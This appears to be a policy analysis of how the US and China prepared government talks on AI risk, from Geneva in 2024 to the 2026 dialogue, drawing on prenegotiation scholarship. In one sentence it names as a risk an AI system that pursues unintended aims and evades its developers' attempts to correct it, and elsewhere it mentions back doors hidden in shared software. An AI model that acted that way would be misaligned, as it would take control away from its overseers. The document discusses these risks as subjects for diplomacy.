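# Agenda Setting and Prenegotiation for Government Talks on AI Safety Risks

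## What prenegotiation is and what it has to settle

Prenegotiation is the phase before formal talks in which governments decide whether to talk, about what, with whom and in what form. In the 1980s, scholars and diplomats developed a separate literature on this phase, drawing on cases such as the Arab–Israeli conflict and the decision to negotiate free trade in North America. Prenegotiation matters now for the United States and China, which have started to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence while quarreling over computer chips and Taiwan. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

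*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes the two governments' official announcements, which nearly match. Each government promises "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for incidents. But the White House calls the subject super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls it AI. The White House says the next exchange will happen "by" November 2026, and Beijing says "in" November. These differences are small, but preparation would normally settle the name of the subject and the date of the meeting.

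An exchange of views is a dialogue, in which neither side's action depends on a concession by the other, whereas in a negotiation each side's commitment depends on the other's. Most research on prenegotiation is about how parties get to negotiations, so it fits the AI talks imperfectly. But a dialogue still needs participants and an agenda, and either government may later want to turn it into something more binding.

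### Where the phase begins and where it ends

Harold Saunders, who was the US assistant secretary of state for the Near East during the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel, complained that theories of negotiation started too late. In his chapter of Bendahmane and McDonald's *International Negotiation* (1984), bargaining at the table is the last of four stages. First the parties define the problem. Next they commit themselves to a negotiated settlement, which requires each leader to judge that the present situation no longer serves the country's interests, that a tolerable settlement exists, that the adversary might keep to it, and that the balance of forces allows a fair bargain. In the third stage they arrange the negotiation, agreeing on its objectives and procedures. Saunders warned that governments can spend "months and even years" on this stage, arguing over diplomatic codewords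 and the shape of the table.

His best illustration is Henry Kissinger's shuttle between Israel and Syria in 1974. More than a week into the 35-day trip, Kissinger told reporters that he was still discussing principles. He had not shown the parties a text or a map, although the Americans had a draft of their own. According to Saunders, Kissinger reasoned that people who start drafting before they have a shared idea of the goal will fight over words and lose sight of the substance.

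Saunders thought that talks would fail unless the parties defined the problem in a way "common enough" that they would be addressing the same issue. William Ury of Harvard's negotiation project objected that Egypt and Israel made peace because they defined the problem differently: Egypt wanted sovereignty over territory and Israel wanted security, so each could have what it cared about most. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein, who edited *Getting to the Table* (1989), the standard collection on prenegotiation, reached a conclusion closer to Ury's. In the five cases she compared, defining the problem was one of the first steps, but the parties did not share a diagnosis. Pantev's *Negotiating in the Balkans* (2000) quotes her findings at length in a survey of the field. To warn each other of an incident, Washington and Beijing need to mean the same thing by the word, though they probably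 do not need the same theory of why AI is dangerous.

Brian Tomlin, who studied the North American free trade decision for Stein's volume, divided the phase into five stages:

1. Problem identification: at least one government adds negotiation to the policies it is considering.
2. Search for options: that government compares the policies and picks negotiation, at least for the moment.
3. Commitment to negotiate: its internal debate moves from whether to negotiate to what it would negotiate.
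4. Agreement to negotiate: it tells the other side, and the other side accepts.
5. Setting the parameters: the two work out the scope of the talks, often incompletely, and this work runs on into the negotiation itself.

Three of these five stages can take place inside a single government. A good deal of prenegotiation is therefore invisible to the other side.

Scholars disagree about when prenegotiation ends. In "Prenegotiation: Phases and Functions", in the same volume, I. William Zartman says it begins when a party considers negotiation and communicates the idea, and ends when the parties agree to formal negotiations or one of them drops the idea. His earlier work with Maureen Berman used a psychological marker, the point at which each side perceives that the other is serious, and allowed that this may come after the formal sessions have opened. Tomlin's last stage has no clear end. Stein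 treats prenegotiation as a separate process that gives the later talks their structure, while Zartman treats it as the first stage of negotiation. Raymond Cohen's definition is the strictest. He worried that scholars would include the whole history of a relationship, and he confined the term to contacts that prepare a negotiation the parties have already agreed to hold, so his phase starts at about the point where Zartman's ends.

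Pantev found no proof that these differences matter in practice, but they have some bearing on the AI talks. Under Zartman's definition, two governments that have agreed only to exchange views could be in prenegotiation, whereas under Cohen's it has not started. An official who took Zartman's end point literally might also relax once both sides had agreed to negotiate, which is when the work of Saunders's third stage and Tomlin's fifth begins. The broader usage, in which prenegotiation lasts until formal talks open, is safer for anyone preparing a meeting.

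### What the phase has to accomplish

Zartman and Stein each listed the functions of prenegotiation, and their lists overlap heavily. The first function is to estimate risks and potential losses. Governments that exchange information before they commit themselves learn what to expect, and they can work out what they would give up through concessions and what they would lose if talks failed. They also lose less by withdrawing at this stage than by leaving formal talks. Stein found that where leaders regard negotiation as a dangerous option, reducing uncertainty takes priority over everything else and determines the order of the steps.

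Much of the risk in talks on AI is that an official who explains which model abilities cause alarm may reveal what the country's own models can do. The chance to learn such things about the other side also makes the talks attractive. Former US officials told the South China Morning Post that safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Beijing could presumably gain similar insight into Washington's.

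Each side also has to learn whether the other will reciprocate. Zartman describes the fear that the other party will see concessions as something to be "banked and run away with". A government that expects this will not make the first concession, and the chance of a settlement can be lost before anyone has proposed terms. Preparatory contacts let the parties test reciprocity with small steps. In a dialogue, where nobody is trading concessions, one side might answer a technical question in detail and see whether the other responds with similar detail.

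Building support at home takes longer. Leaders who have described a rival as an enemy need to prepare their own officials and public for a compromise, and to assemble a coalition that gains from one. Zartman also argued that whichever side first accepts the need to negotiate should informally help build such a coalition in the other country. That advice looks hard for Washington and Beijing to follow, because visible foreign involvement could discredit the people it was meant to help.

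Governments also use prenegotiation to consider alternatives to their present policy and to compare possible agreements, discarding the worst outcomes and narrowing the rest to a few promising ones. This search does not always lead directly to talks. Saunders described how the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat spent almost a year in the early 1970s reviewing European, Soviet, American, oil and military options for ending the impasse with Israel. Sadat concluded that only a limited war would draw in the superpowers and make negotiation possible, and he went to war in 1973.

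In Pantev's reading, Zartman and Stein agree completely on only one function of prenegotiation, which is choosing the participants. This choice can raise the central issue of the dispute. When Arab governments proclaimed the Palestine Liberation Organization the sole representative of the Palestinians in 1974, and Israel refused to negotiate with it, the argument over including the organization was also about whether the Palestinians were a people with political claims. Rank causes a more ordinary problem. David McGaffey, who taught political studies to US diplomats, observed at the conference that led to Bendahmane and McDonald's volume that governments pick the heads of their delegations by protocol and not necessarily by competence.

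The last function of prenegotiation is to set the boundaries of the agenda, and Stein's evidence is most specific on this point. In at least half of her cases, the preparatory phase produced an agenda. In the others it produced only a rough outline, but the parties still established what they would not discuss, and this alone reduced uncertainty. An agenda also groups items into packages, so whoever writes it decides which trades are possible later. If chips and safety tests are on the same agenda, one government can make progress on safety tests depend on progress on chips, which is called issue linkage.

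Such choices can outlast the people who make them. Fred Iklé, a former director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that the Johnson administration had shaped the structure, categories and outcome of both SALT agreements, the US–Soviet arms treaties that later presidents signed in the 1970s. A poorly chosen item caused trouble in the Vienna talks on reducing forces in Central Europe. Western governments proposed that each alliance cut to 700,000 ground troops, with the cuts calculated from present strength. The parties then had to agree on how many troops were already there, but they could not, because their figures differed and Moscow would not release enough data to reconcile them. Years later, a former member of the American team asked why the present figure mattered if the West could verify the final ceiling. Jonathan Dean, who had represented the United States at the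 talks, thought that this was perhaps the more fruitful approach.

Stein also held that prenegotiation can have value even if no agreement follows. Her findings suggest this is because governments keep what they have learned about each other's limits, and about which subjects the other will refuse to discuss, after the talks lapse. Saunders described a similar benefit in the Middle East. He said American officials in the 1970s did not expect to solve the Palestinian problem, but pursuing a settlement gave them a way to manage the conflict and improved US relations with governments on both sides.

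It is less certain how far good preparation causes good results. *The Critical Role of Prenegotiations in Ethno-National Conflicts*, on Cyprus and the Israeli–Palestinian Annapolis process, starts from the many cases in which adversaries agreed to talk and then deadlocked, so that in hindsight their agreement to meet seemed a technicality. A companion study of Cyprus, *Pre-negotiation and its limits in ethno-national conflicts*, examines how the factors that brought the adversaries into official talks relate to the prospects for an agreement. Conflicts over land and recognition are a severe test of preparation, and technical talks on AI may well be easier. Still, the evidence for preparation comes from a small number of cases, and there is no way to know how any of them would have turned out without it.

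### Two tables at once

Support at home limits what any delegation can promise. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international bargaining as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each needs approval from constituents at home, whether by a formal vote or through the cooperation of agencies, companies or the armed forces. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win this approval a side's "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap. A classroom exercise in Bendahmane and McDonald illustrates the overlap: a seller who must get at least $300,000 and a buyer who can pay at most $550,000 can settle anywhere in between. Suppose the seller's family now insists on $450,000. A sale becomes less likely, but any sale will favour the seller. In Putnam's account, weak support at home endangers an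 agreement but also strengthens the negotiator's bargaining position, so negotiators have a reason to exaggerate how weak it is.

A government can also break its word without meaning to, when its constituents refuse to carry out what its negotiators signed. Putnam calls this involuntary defection and notes that the other side may be unable to tell it from cheating. Domestic constraints like these are not limited to democracies. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. In the AI talks, the domestic groups whose support matters would include members of Congress and chip companies in the United States, and ministries, the armed forces and the Communist Party leadership in China. Preparation has to include these groups too. One contributor to Bendahmane and McDonald guessed that Ellsworth Bunker, who negotiated over the Panama Canal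 for the United States, spent 95 percent of his effort on disagreements within his own government. The same contributor doubted that it is wise to settle every internal dispute in advance, since a compromise fixed at home can leave the negotiator no room to bargain abroad.

### AI risks, chips and Taiwan

The first of three subjects in any US–China conversation about AI safety is the risks themselves, which come mainly from frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence. Someone may use a model to help make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Developers may lose control of a system that pursues aims they did not intend and evades their attempts to correct it. Or a system may fail by accident in a power grid or a military command post. Pathogens and self-spreading software can cross borders, so each government has a stake in the other's precautions. Washington worries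 about attacks on Americans and about what China's armed forces could do with the technology. Beijing worries about threats to public order and to the Party's control, and it also wants the technology to grow. It called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

That wish leads directly to export controls, the US rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools, rented computing power and some models. The US Commerce Department imposed the first broad set in October 2022, and Washington has since tightened and loosened them. US officials want to slow China's military use of AI and keep an American lead, and the controls target chips because companies need very large numbers of advanced ones to train a frontier model. Beijing regards the controls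 as an attempt to hold back China's development and has spent heavily on its own chip industry. Export controls are hard to keep out of a safety meeting. A Chinese delegation can argue that a country which withholds the benefits of AI has little standing to discuss its risks. An American delegation may fear that Beijing will offer cooperation on safety in return for chips.

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people. The People's Republic of China has never ruled it but claims it as Chinese territory, and has not ruled out taking it by force. Beijing sees this as a matter of sovereignty and of a civil war that never formally ended. The United States ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, but a law passed that year commits it to supplying the island with defensive arms, and most presidents have left open whether American forces would defend it. Washington cares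 about Taiwan partly because its credibility with Pacific allies is at stake, and partly because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, including many that the export controls cover. Beijing has more than once suspended talks with Washington on other subjects in protest at American dealings with Taiwan. It could suspend talks on AI for the same reason, even if Taiwan is not on the agenda.

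## Geneva in 2024 and the talks of 2026: what was prepared

Washington and Beijing have tried twice to start government talks on AI. The first attempt began with a promise in November 2023 and led to a single meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. The second began at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 and is still under way. Both times the presidents agreed to hold talks before officials had worked out the details, so officials had to do most of the preparation between the summit and the first session. They had to settle the purpose of the talks, the agenda, the participants, the meaning of the main terms, and what would happen afterwards. The public record of how far they got is incomplete because governments often keep agreed agendas private.

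### Geneva, May 2024

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023, they made the first commitment to government talks on the risks of advanced AI systems. The talks took another six months to begin. In January 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed a date in the spring with the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi. In late April Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in Beijing that the talks would begin within weeks.

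Shortly before the delegations met on 14 May, American officials told reporters that they were not looking for specific results and that US controls on technology were not open to negotiation. Washington had therefore already limited the agenda. In Stein's cases, the parties worked out such limits together. There is no public sign that Beijing had accepted Washington's limit, and the Chinese delegation complained about the restrictions in Geneva.

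The two governments chose different kinds of officials to lead their delegations. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His department does not usually conduct technical negotiations on AI governance, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Officials from China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator came to support him.

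Geopolitechs infers that Washington treated the talks as a specialized channel for managing AI risk, while Beijing also saw them as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used climate talks. These aims can coexist, but they imply different tests of success. A Chinese diplomat could think the meeting worthwhile because it took place, while an American technology official would probably want to learn more about how China tests its models.

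The two governments published separate accounts and issued no joint statement. American officials called the discussion "candid and constructive", and Chinese officials called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both acknowledged that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, and both favored further contact. The Americans presented an open line on AI safety as part of "responsibly managing competition". They also said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, but gave no examples. Geopolitechs suspects they meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese account referred to what the leaders had agreed near San Francisco and recorded strong objections to US pressure on China's AI sector, including chip controls.

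The delegations also differed over who should write international rules. Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role and standards to rest on "broad consensus", so that a small group of countries cannot set them. Washington did not endorse a central role for the UN. It spoke of building "global consensus" and avoided firmer words such as rules and standards. The two phrases are so similar that a reader of the two accounts could easily miss the disagreement. Preparation could not have resolved the disagreement, but it might have kept the subject out of a first meeting about safety.

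Geopolitechs described Geneva as a meeting for "setting up the table" and found the lack of agreements unsurprising given how tense relations were. That seems fair for one day of talks, but the value of such a meeting depends heavily on whether there is a second one, and the follow-up was the least prepared part. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the two sides agreed to hold another round "at an appropriate time" but set no date, and it never took place.

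### The nuclear statement and the gap

The best-known commitment of this period came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time American and Chinese leaders had confirmed that AI should not be allowed to decide on a nuclear strike.

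The commitment covers only the decision to use a weapon, so both armed forces remain free to use AI in early warning, intelligence analysis and advice to commanders. It also included no procedure for checking compliance. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He has proposed that the two governments agree on detailed red lines and ways of assessing risk, and invite other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia to join the pledge. His views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article that surveys Chinese opinion.

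The same article credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the nuclear agreement. This is possible, since the dialogue came first, but the timing does not prove it. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, so the idea predated the Geneva meeting, and two presidents can agree on a sentence without a technical dialogue beforehand.

Official contacts on AI risk lapsed after Lima. Many people expected Donald Trump to restart a safety dialogue after he returned to office in January 2025, but according to Geopolitechs his administration was lukewarm, and the real bargaining over AI was about chips and computing power. By May 2026 the two governments had gone two years without formally discussing AI risks.

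### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told a reporter who had asked about AI that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives his statement in two sentences. Guo also said that the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance, but he did not give a date, name a delegation or single out a particular risk. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had made no formal announcement of its own by then.

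Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a "protocol" on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He had been discussing a sudden jump in the power of American models, and gave Anthropic's Mythos as the example. Keeping such models from criminals and terrorists is a fairly specific aim that Beijing could share. But Bessent did not explain whether the protocol would be a set of practices for each country to follow, an agreement between them, or just a procedure for talking.

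Trump sounded less committed than Bessent. When Fox News asked him about guardrails, he said that he had discussed them with Xi but that they were hard to adopt while the two countries were competing. He added that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent had reached Tomlin's stage of commitment, but it is not clear that Trump had.

Chinese specialists suggested many subjects for the agenda. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects in which the two countries' interests overlap. Her examples were technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises based on AI-related scenarios, a dialogue on terminology, and communication about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supported mutual exchange on testing methods and incident reports, but she warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks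 that Washington had defined alone. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, who unlike these scholars speaks for the government, had urged both countries before the summit to "check brakes before setting off". That metaphor could cover many more subjects than Bessent's concern about non-state actors.

Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the summit could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. On the public evidence, the summit achieved the procedural part. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, a timetable Beijing did not confirm, and the first session took place after about eighteen weeks.

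### The summer of 2026

On 21 July Reuters reported that the US and China would hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, but had not fixed the dates (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to dominate the leaders' discussion. Intellectual property is an American commercial grievance, so the US could also link AI safety to another dispute, as China had done in Geneva by raising chips.

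The two sides gave their publics different explanations for the talks. Trump and Bessent told American audiences in May that China was well behind. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Both explanations make the talks easier to defend at home, but they make later concessions harder to explain, because a public that believes its country is ahead will wonder why it should give anything up.

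Two people briefed on the planning said Bessent would lead an AI session in mid-September, the first of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, Reuters reported on 7 September. One of them said Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that would help prevent such attacks. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) also quoted a White House official who said no AI-related meeting was planned for mid-September.

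These proposals are more specific than anything either government had published, and they differ somewhat from the protocol of May. Bessent had talked about keeping models out of the wrong hands, whereas a scheme for sharing information about attacks assumes that the wrong people already have one. The two aims are compatible but require different participants, because the first concerns how companies secure and release their models and the second the agencies and firms that detect intrusions.

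Meanwhile, non-officials were meeting regularly. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of talks at think tanks and universities, where American and Chinese experts discussed the shared dangers of AI and what to do about them. Such meetings, known as Track 2, can prepare material for governments, but they cannot commit a government to an agenda, so officials still had to do that themselves.

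### New York, 20 September 2026

The official session took place on Sunday 20 September, four days before the summit. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one, which included the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. It was the eighth round of the two governments' economic and trade consultations, and it dealt mostly with tariffs, a trade truce and new councils for trade and investment. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline but in only one sentence of the text. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage for Trump-Xi* (2026) reports that the officials discussed a channel for AI concerns. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to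 threaten national security.

On 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry described this as the two sides' first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carries an English version of the statement. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, from state television's news service 央视新闻, carries a fuller Chinese text and identifies He and Bessent as the two leads for the AI discussion. "First" applies to the trade mechanism, so the ministry was not denying that the Geneva talks had happened. But the wording suggests that Beijing regards the 2026 talks as a new series with new officials in charge.

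This differed from what Reuters' sources had described. AI was one item in a round of trade talks, and the officials discussing it were also responsible for tariffs. The White House denial of 7 September may have been accurate in this narrow sense. The leads, a vice premier and a Treasury secretary, are far more senior than the officials who went to Geneva and can take a proposal directly to their presidents. But neither specializes in AI, and a crowded trade agenda leaves little time for a technical subject.

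*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by the state television commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that time had been very short. The two countries therefore planned to take up specific issues at their next dialogue, in November, according to this person. If that is right, officials knew that they had agreed to a dialogue before deciding what it would cover.

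The article suggests three directions for the November talks. Officials could first work out how to classify AI risks and decide which ones count as major. They could settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to do so. Finally, they could place AI governance in a wider framework in which more countries have a voice. A summary printed above the article presents these subjects as the agenda for November, but the article itself offers them only as realistic possibilities and does not attribute them to either delegation. An American official preparing for November could reasonably treat them as a hint of Beijing's interests, but not as something anyone had agreed to.

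### The Washington texts

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, the White House published its list of results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The AI Dialogue is seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, between cooperation on drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. The two governments' descriptions of the dialogue differ less than the claims they made around it.

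The White House, for example, said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list doesn't include this agreement, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi used only the term "AI" when he briefed reporters on the visit.

Officials on each side then described the purpose differently. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and believed the two countries should draw on their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", which sounds like a criticism of export controls. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, was more concerned with limits.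 Stan reported that he wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Yuyuan Tantian's last suggestion, a framework with more countries, would face that objection. The delegations in Geneva had already disagreed on this in 2024.

Washington and Beijing also use slightly different political language around the talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), its summary of the May summit, refers to a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese list of September puts "respect" before both words. Wang explained that this includes respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity and for the other side's core interests, a phrase that Beijing regularly applies to Taiwan. The AI Dialogue is one result of a visit that Beijing describes in these terms,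 and Beijing could cite them later if it wanted to suspend the talks.

The Chinese list gives almost no practical details. It does not name the head of either delegation, set out an agenda or specify who will run the channel for incidents. Stan found no definition of an incident in the American fact sheet, and Berkowitz added that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other. It is also unclear whether the dialogue belongs to the trade consultations. The New York session was part of them, but the Chinese list has the consultations as item five and the AI Dialogue as a separate item. Perhaps He and Bessent will continue to lead it, or perhaps the foreign ministry and the State Department will take it back. An agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication is another separate item.

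Trade has moved faster than AI. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts looked like an attempt to make the improvement in relations last (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The new Board of Trade fits that description. The White House said that the board had started work in the week of the summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the board held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November and that the two governments planned a meeting of its agriculture working group soon afterwards. Neither government has announced a working group for the AI Dialogue.

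### November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said in a speech that the United States and China had launched a new dialogue on AI, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He was more likely describing the dialogue the leaders had announced in September than a session that had just taken place.

Six days later, in the week the leaders were due to meet, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Also on 16 November, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether an agreement that Washington had signed with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the leaders' meeting. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to drawing ideological lines in AI and to "closed and exclusive" small circles,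 then said that the two sides were in contact about the meeting, according to the China News Service report *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026).

Trump and Xi met as planned on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen and talked for about an hour. It was their third meeting of the year. Washington had not held back a chip measure for the sake of the AI talks, and Beijing had not canceled a summit over one, which suggests that the presidents can meet despite the dispute over chips. This is weaker evidence about an AI session between officials, because a government can postpone one of those with few consequences and little publicity. The restrictions also continued, and by 24 November the Chinese news site Caixin was reporting that Washington had put several Southeast Asian companies on its export control blacklist.

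Speaking to CNBC about Shenzhen on 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length, and his wording changes. He first says humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, then that the technology must not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

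These are different rules. If a commander orders an attack and sends out drones that choose their own targets, the last version would permit it because a human launched the operation, but the first would probably forbid it because the drones are making military decisions alone. An officer who had to follow the understanding would need to know which version the presidents meant and what counts as "major".

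Beijing publicly emphasized a more general point. According to Caixin's headline on the meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it does not mention the armed forces, and it describes what Xi wanted rather than what the two men had agreed. The Lima commitment of 2024 is firmer because both governments published it and it concerned one specific decision. Until they publish a joint text on Shenzhen, it would be safer to treat Bessent's version as one participant's description of a conversation.

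It is uncertain whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Caixin (财新网) opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described it as set for that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of a session by early December, but officials may have met quietly, and either government could decide to count the conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. If nothing took place, the second attempt missed its first deadline, having already missed Bessent's timetable in the summer.

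Writing in Caixin, Gilad Abiri called the September agreement a good first step, but pointed out that an incident-reporting system operates only after something has gone wrong. He proposed that after that session the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful model. This topic would be much more demanding because it concerns the rules each country applies to its own companies.

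Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, Patrick (2026) reported in July that Washington had cut back the G20's own agenda and saw the event largely as a setting for the two leaders. Their known business is economic: they have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and decide what to do about a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. AI may come up, but a multilateral discussion of it looks unlikely, because Washington has asked the G20 not to govern the technology. Officials on both sides will also have limited time for other subjects with the truce about to expire.

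### The two attempts compared

The 2026 talks have produced more on paper than the Geneva meeting did in 2024. The governments have named a dialogue, promised a channel for incidents and set a month for the next exchange, and much more senior people have taken part. In 2024, however, each government sent a delegation to a meeting solely on AI. It is not yet clear who would attend such a meeting now.

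| What officials had to settle | Geneva, 2024 | The talks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Talks on the risks of advanced AI. Beijing also wanted to steady the wider relationship. | An exchange of views on risks and benefits, plus a channel for incidents. Bessent's stated aim in May was to keep powerful models from non-state actors. |
| Agenda | No published agenda. Washington ruled out negotiation on its technology controls, and Beijing complained about them anyway. | No published agenda. AI was one item in the New York trade talks, and officials left the specific issues for November. |
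| Participants | Settled before the meeting. The National Security Council and State Department led for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry led for China. | Bessent and He Lifeng led in New York. Neither government has publicly named a lead for the next exchange. |
| Terms | No published definitions. The two sides used similar words for different views of global governance. | No agreed name for the technology in the two governments' texts, and no public definition of an incident. |
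| Follow-up | Agreement in August 2024 on a second round, without a date. It never took place. | An exchange due in November 2026, with no public account of one by early December. The leaders expect to meet in Miami in mid-December. |

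## Sorting AI risks by whether they can be discussed separately

American and Chinese officials and scholars have suggested many subjects for the new dialogue. Whoever chooses among them needs to know which are separable, meaning that the two sides can make progress on them while a specific dispute stays unresolved. An issue can be separable from one dispute but not from another. In 2024, for example, the two governments agreed that humans must control nuclear launch decisions even as they argued about chips, but a crisis over Taiwan could end their talks about nuclear weapons in a day.

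Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar who proposed detailed red lines for nuclear command, divides AI issues into two groups in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). The first group covers matters of competition, which include chips, computing power, models and export controls. The second covers shared risks: cyberattacks that use AI, biological risks, and loss of control over AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. This division is a sensible start, but a conversation about a shared risk can quickly turn into one about competition, because a warning about what a model can do also reveals how capable it is.

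Five questions allow a finer sorting:

1. Information: can officials discuss the issue without data on chips, computing power or model performance?
2. Balance: would action leave the balance of power roughly unchanged?
3. Self-interest: would each side gain by acting alone?
4. Attendance: can the necessary experts come without the military or the trade ministries?
5. Checking: can each side check the other's conduct without intrusive inspection?

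An issue can belong on an agenda without passing all five tests. Information and attendance matter from the first meeting, because participants can reveal secrets or fail to turn up before anyone has made a commitment. Balance and checking matter more once a government is deciding whether to change what it does.

### What a delegation would give away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identified four dangers for a country that does safety research with a rival. Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones. It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead. It could expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as weak points in the country's digital infrastructure. And it could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software the two sides built together.

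They then judged how far each danger applies to four areas of research that people have proposed for cooperation:

- Protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices, carry minimal risk on all four counts, because they mostly set down what everyone already knows.
- Verification covers methods for checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. The risk of advancing anyone's capabilities is minimal, and the risks of exposing secrets and enabling harm lie between minimal and moderate.
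- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The risk to secrets is moderate, because a test for help with biological weapons or hacking requires specialist knowledge. The other three risks lie between minimal and moderate.
- Infrastructure includes shared computing clusters and software tools. The risks to secrets and of enabling harm are both moderate, since a rival could misuse a cluster or tamper with it. The two risks concerning capabilities lie between minimal and moderate.

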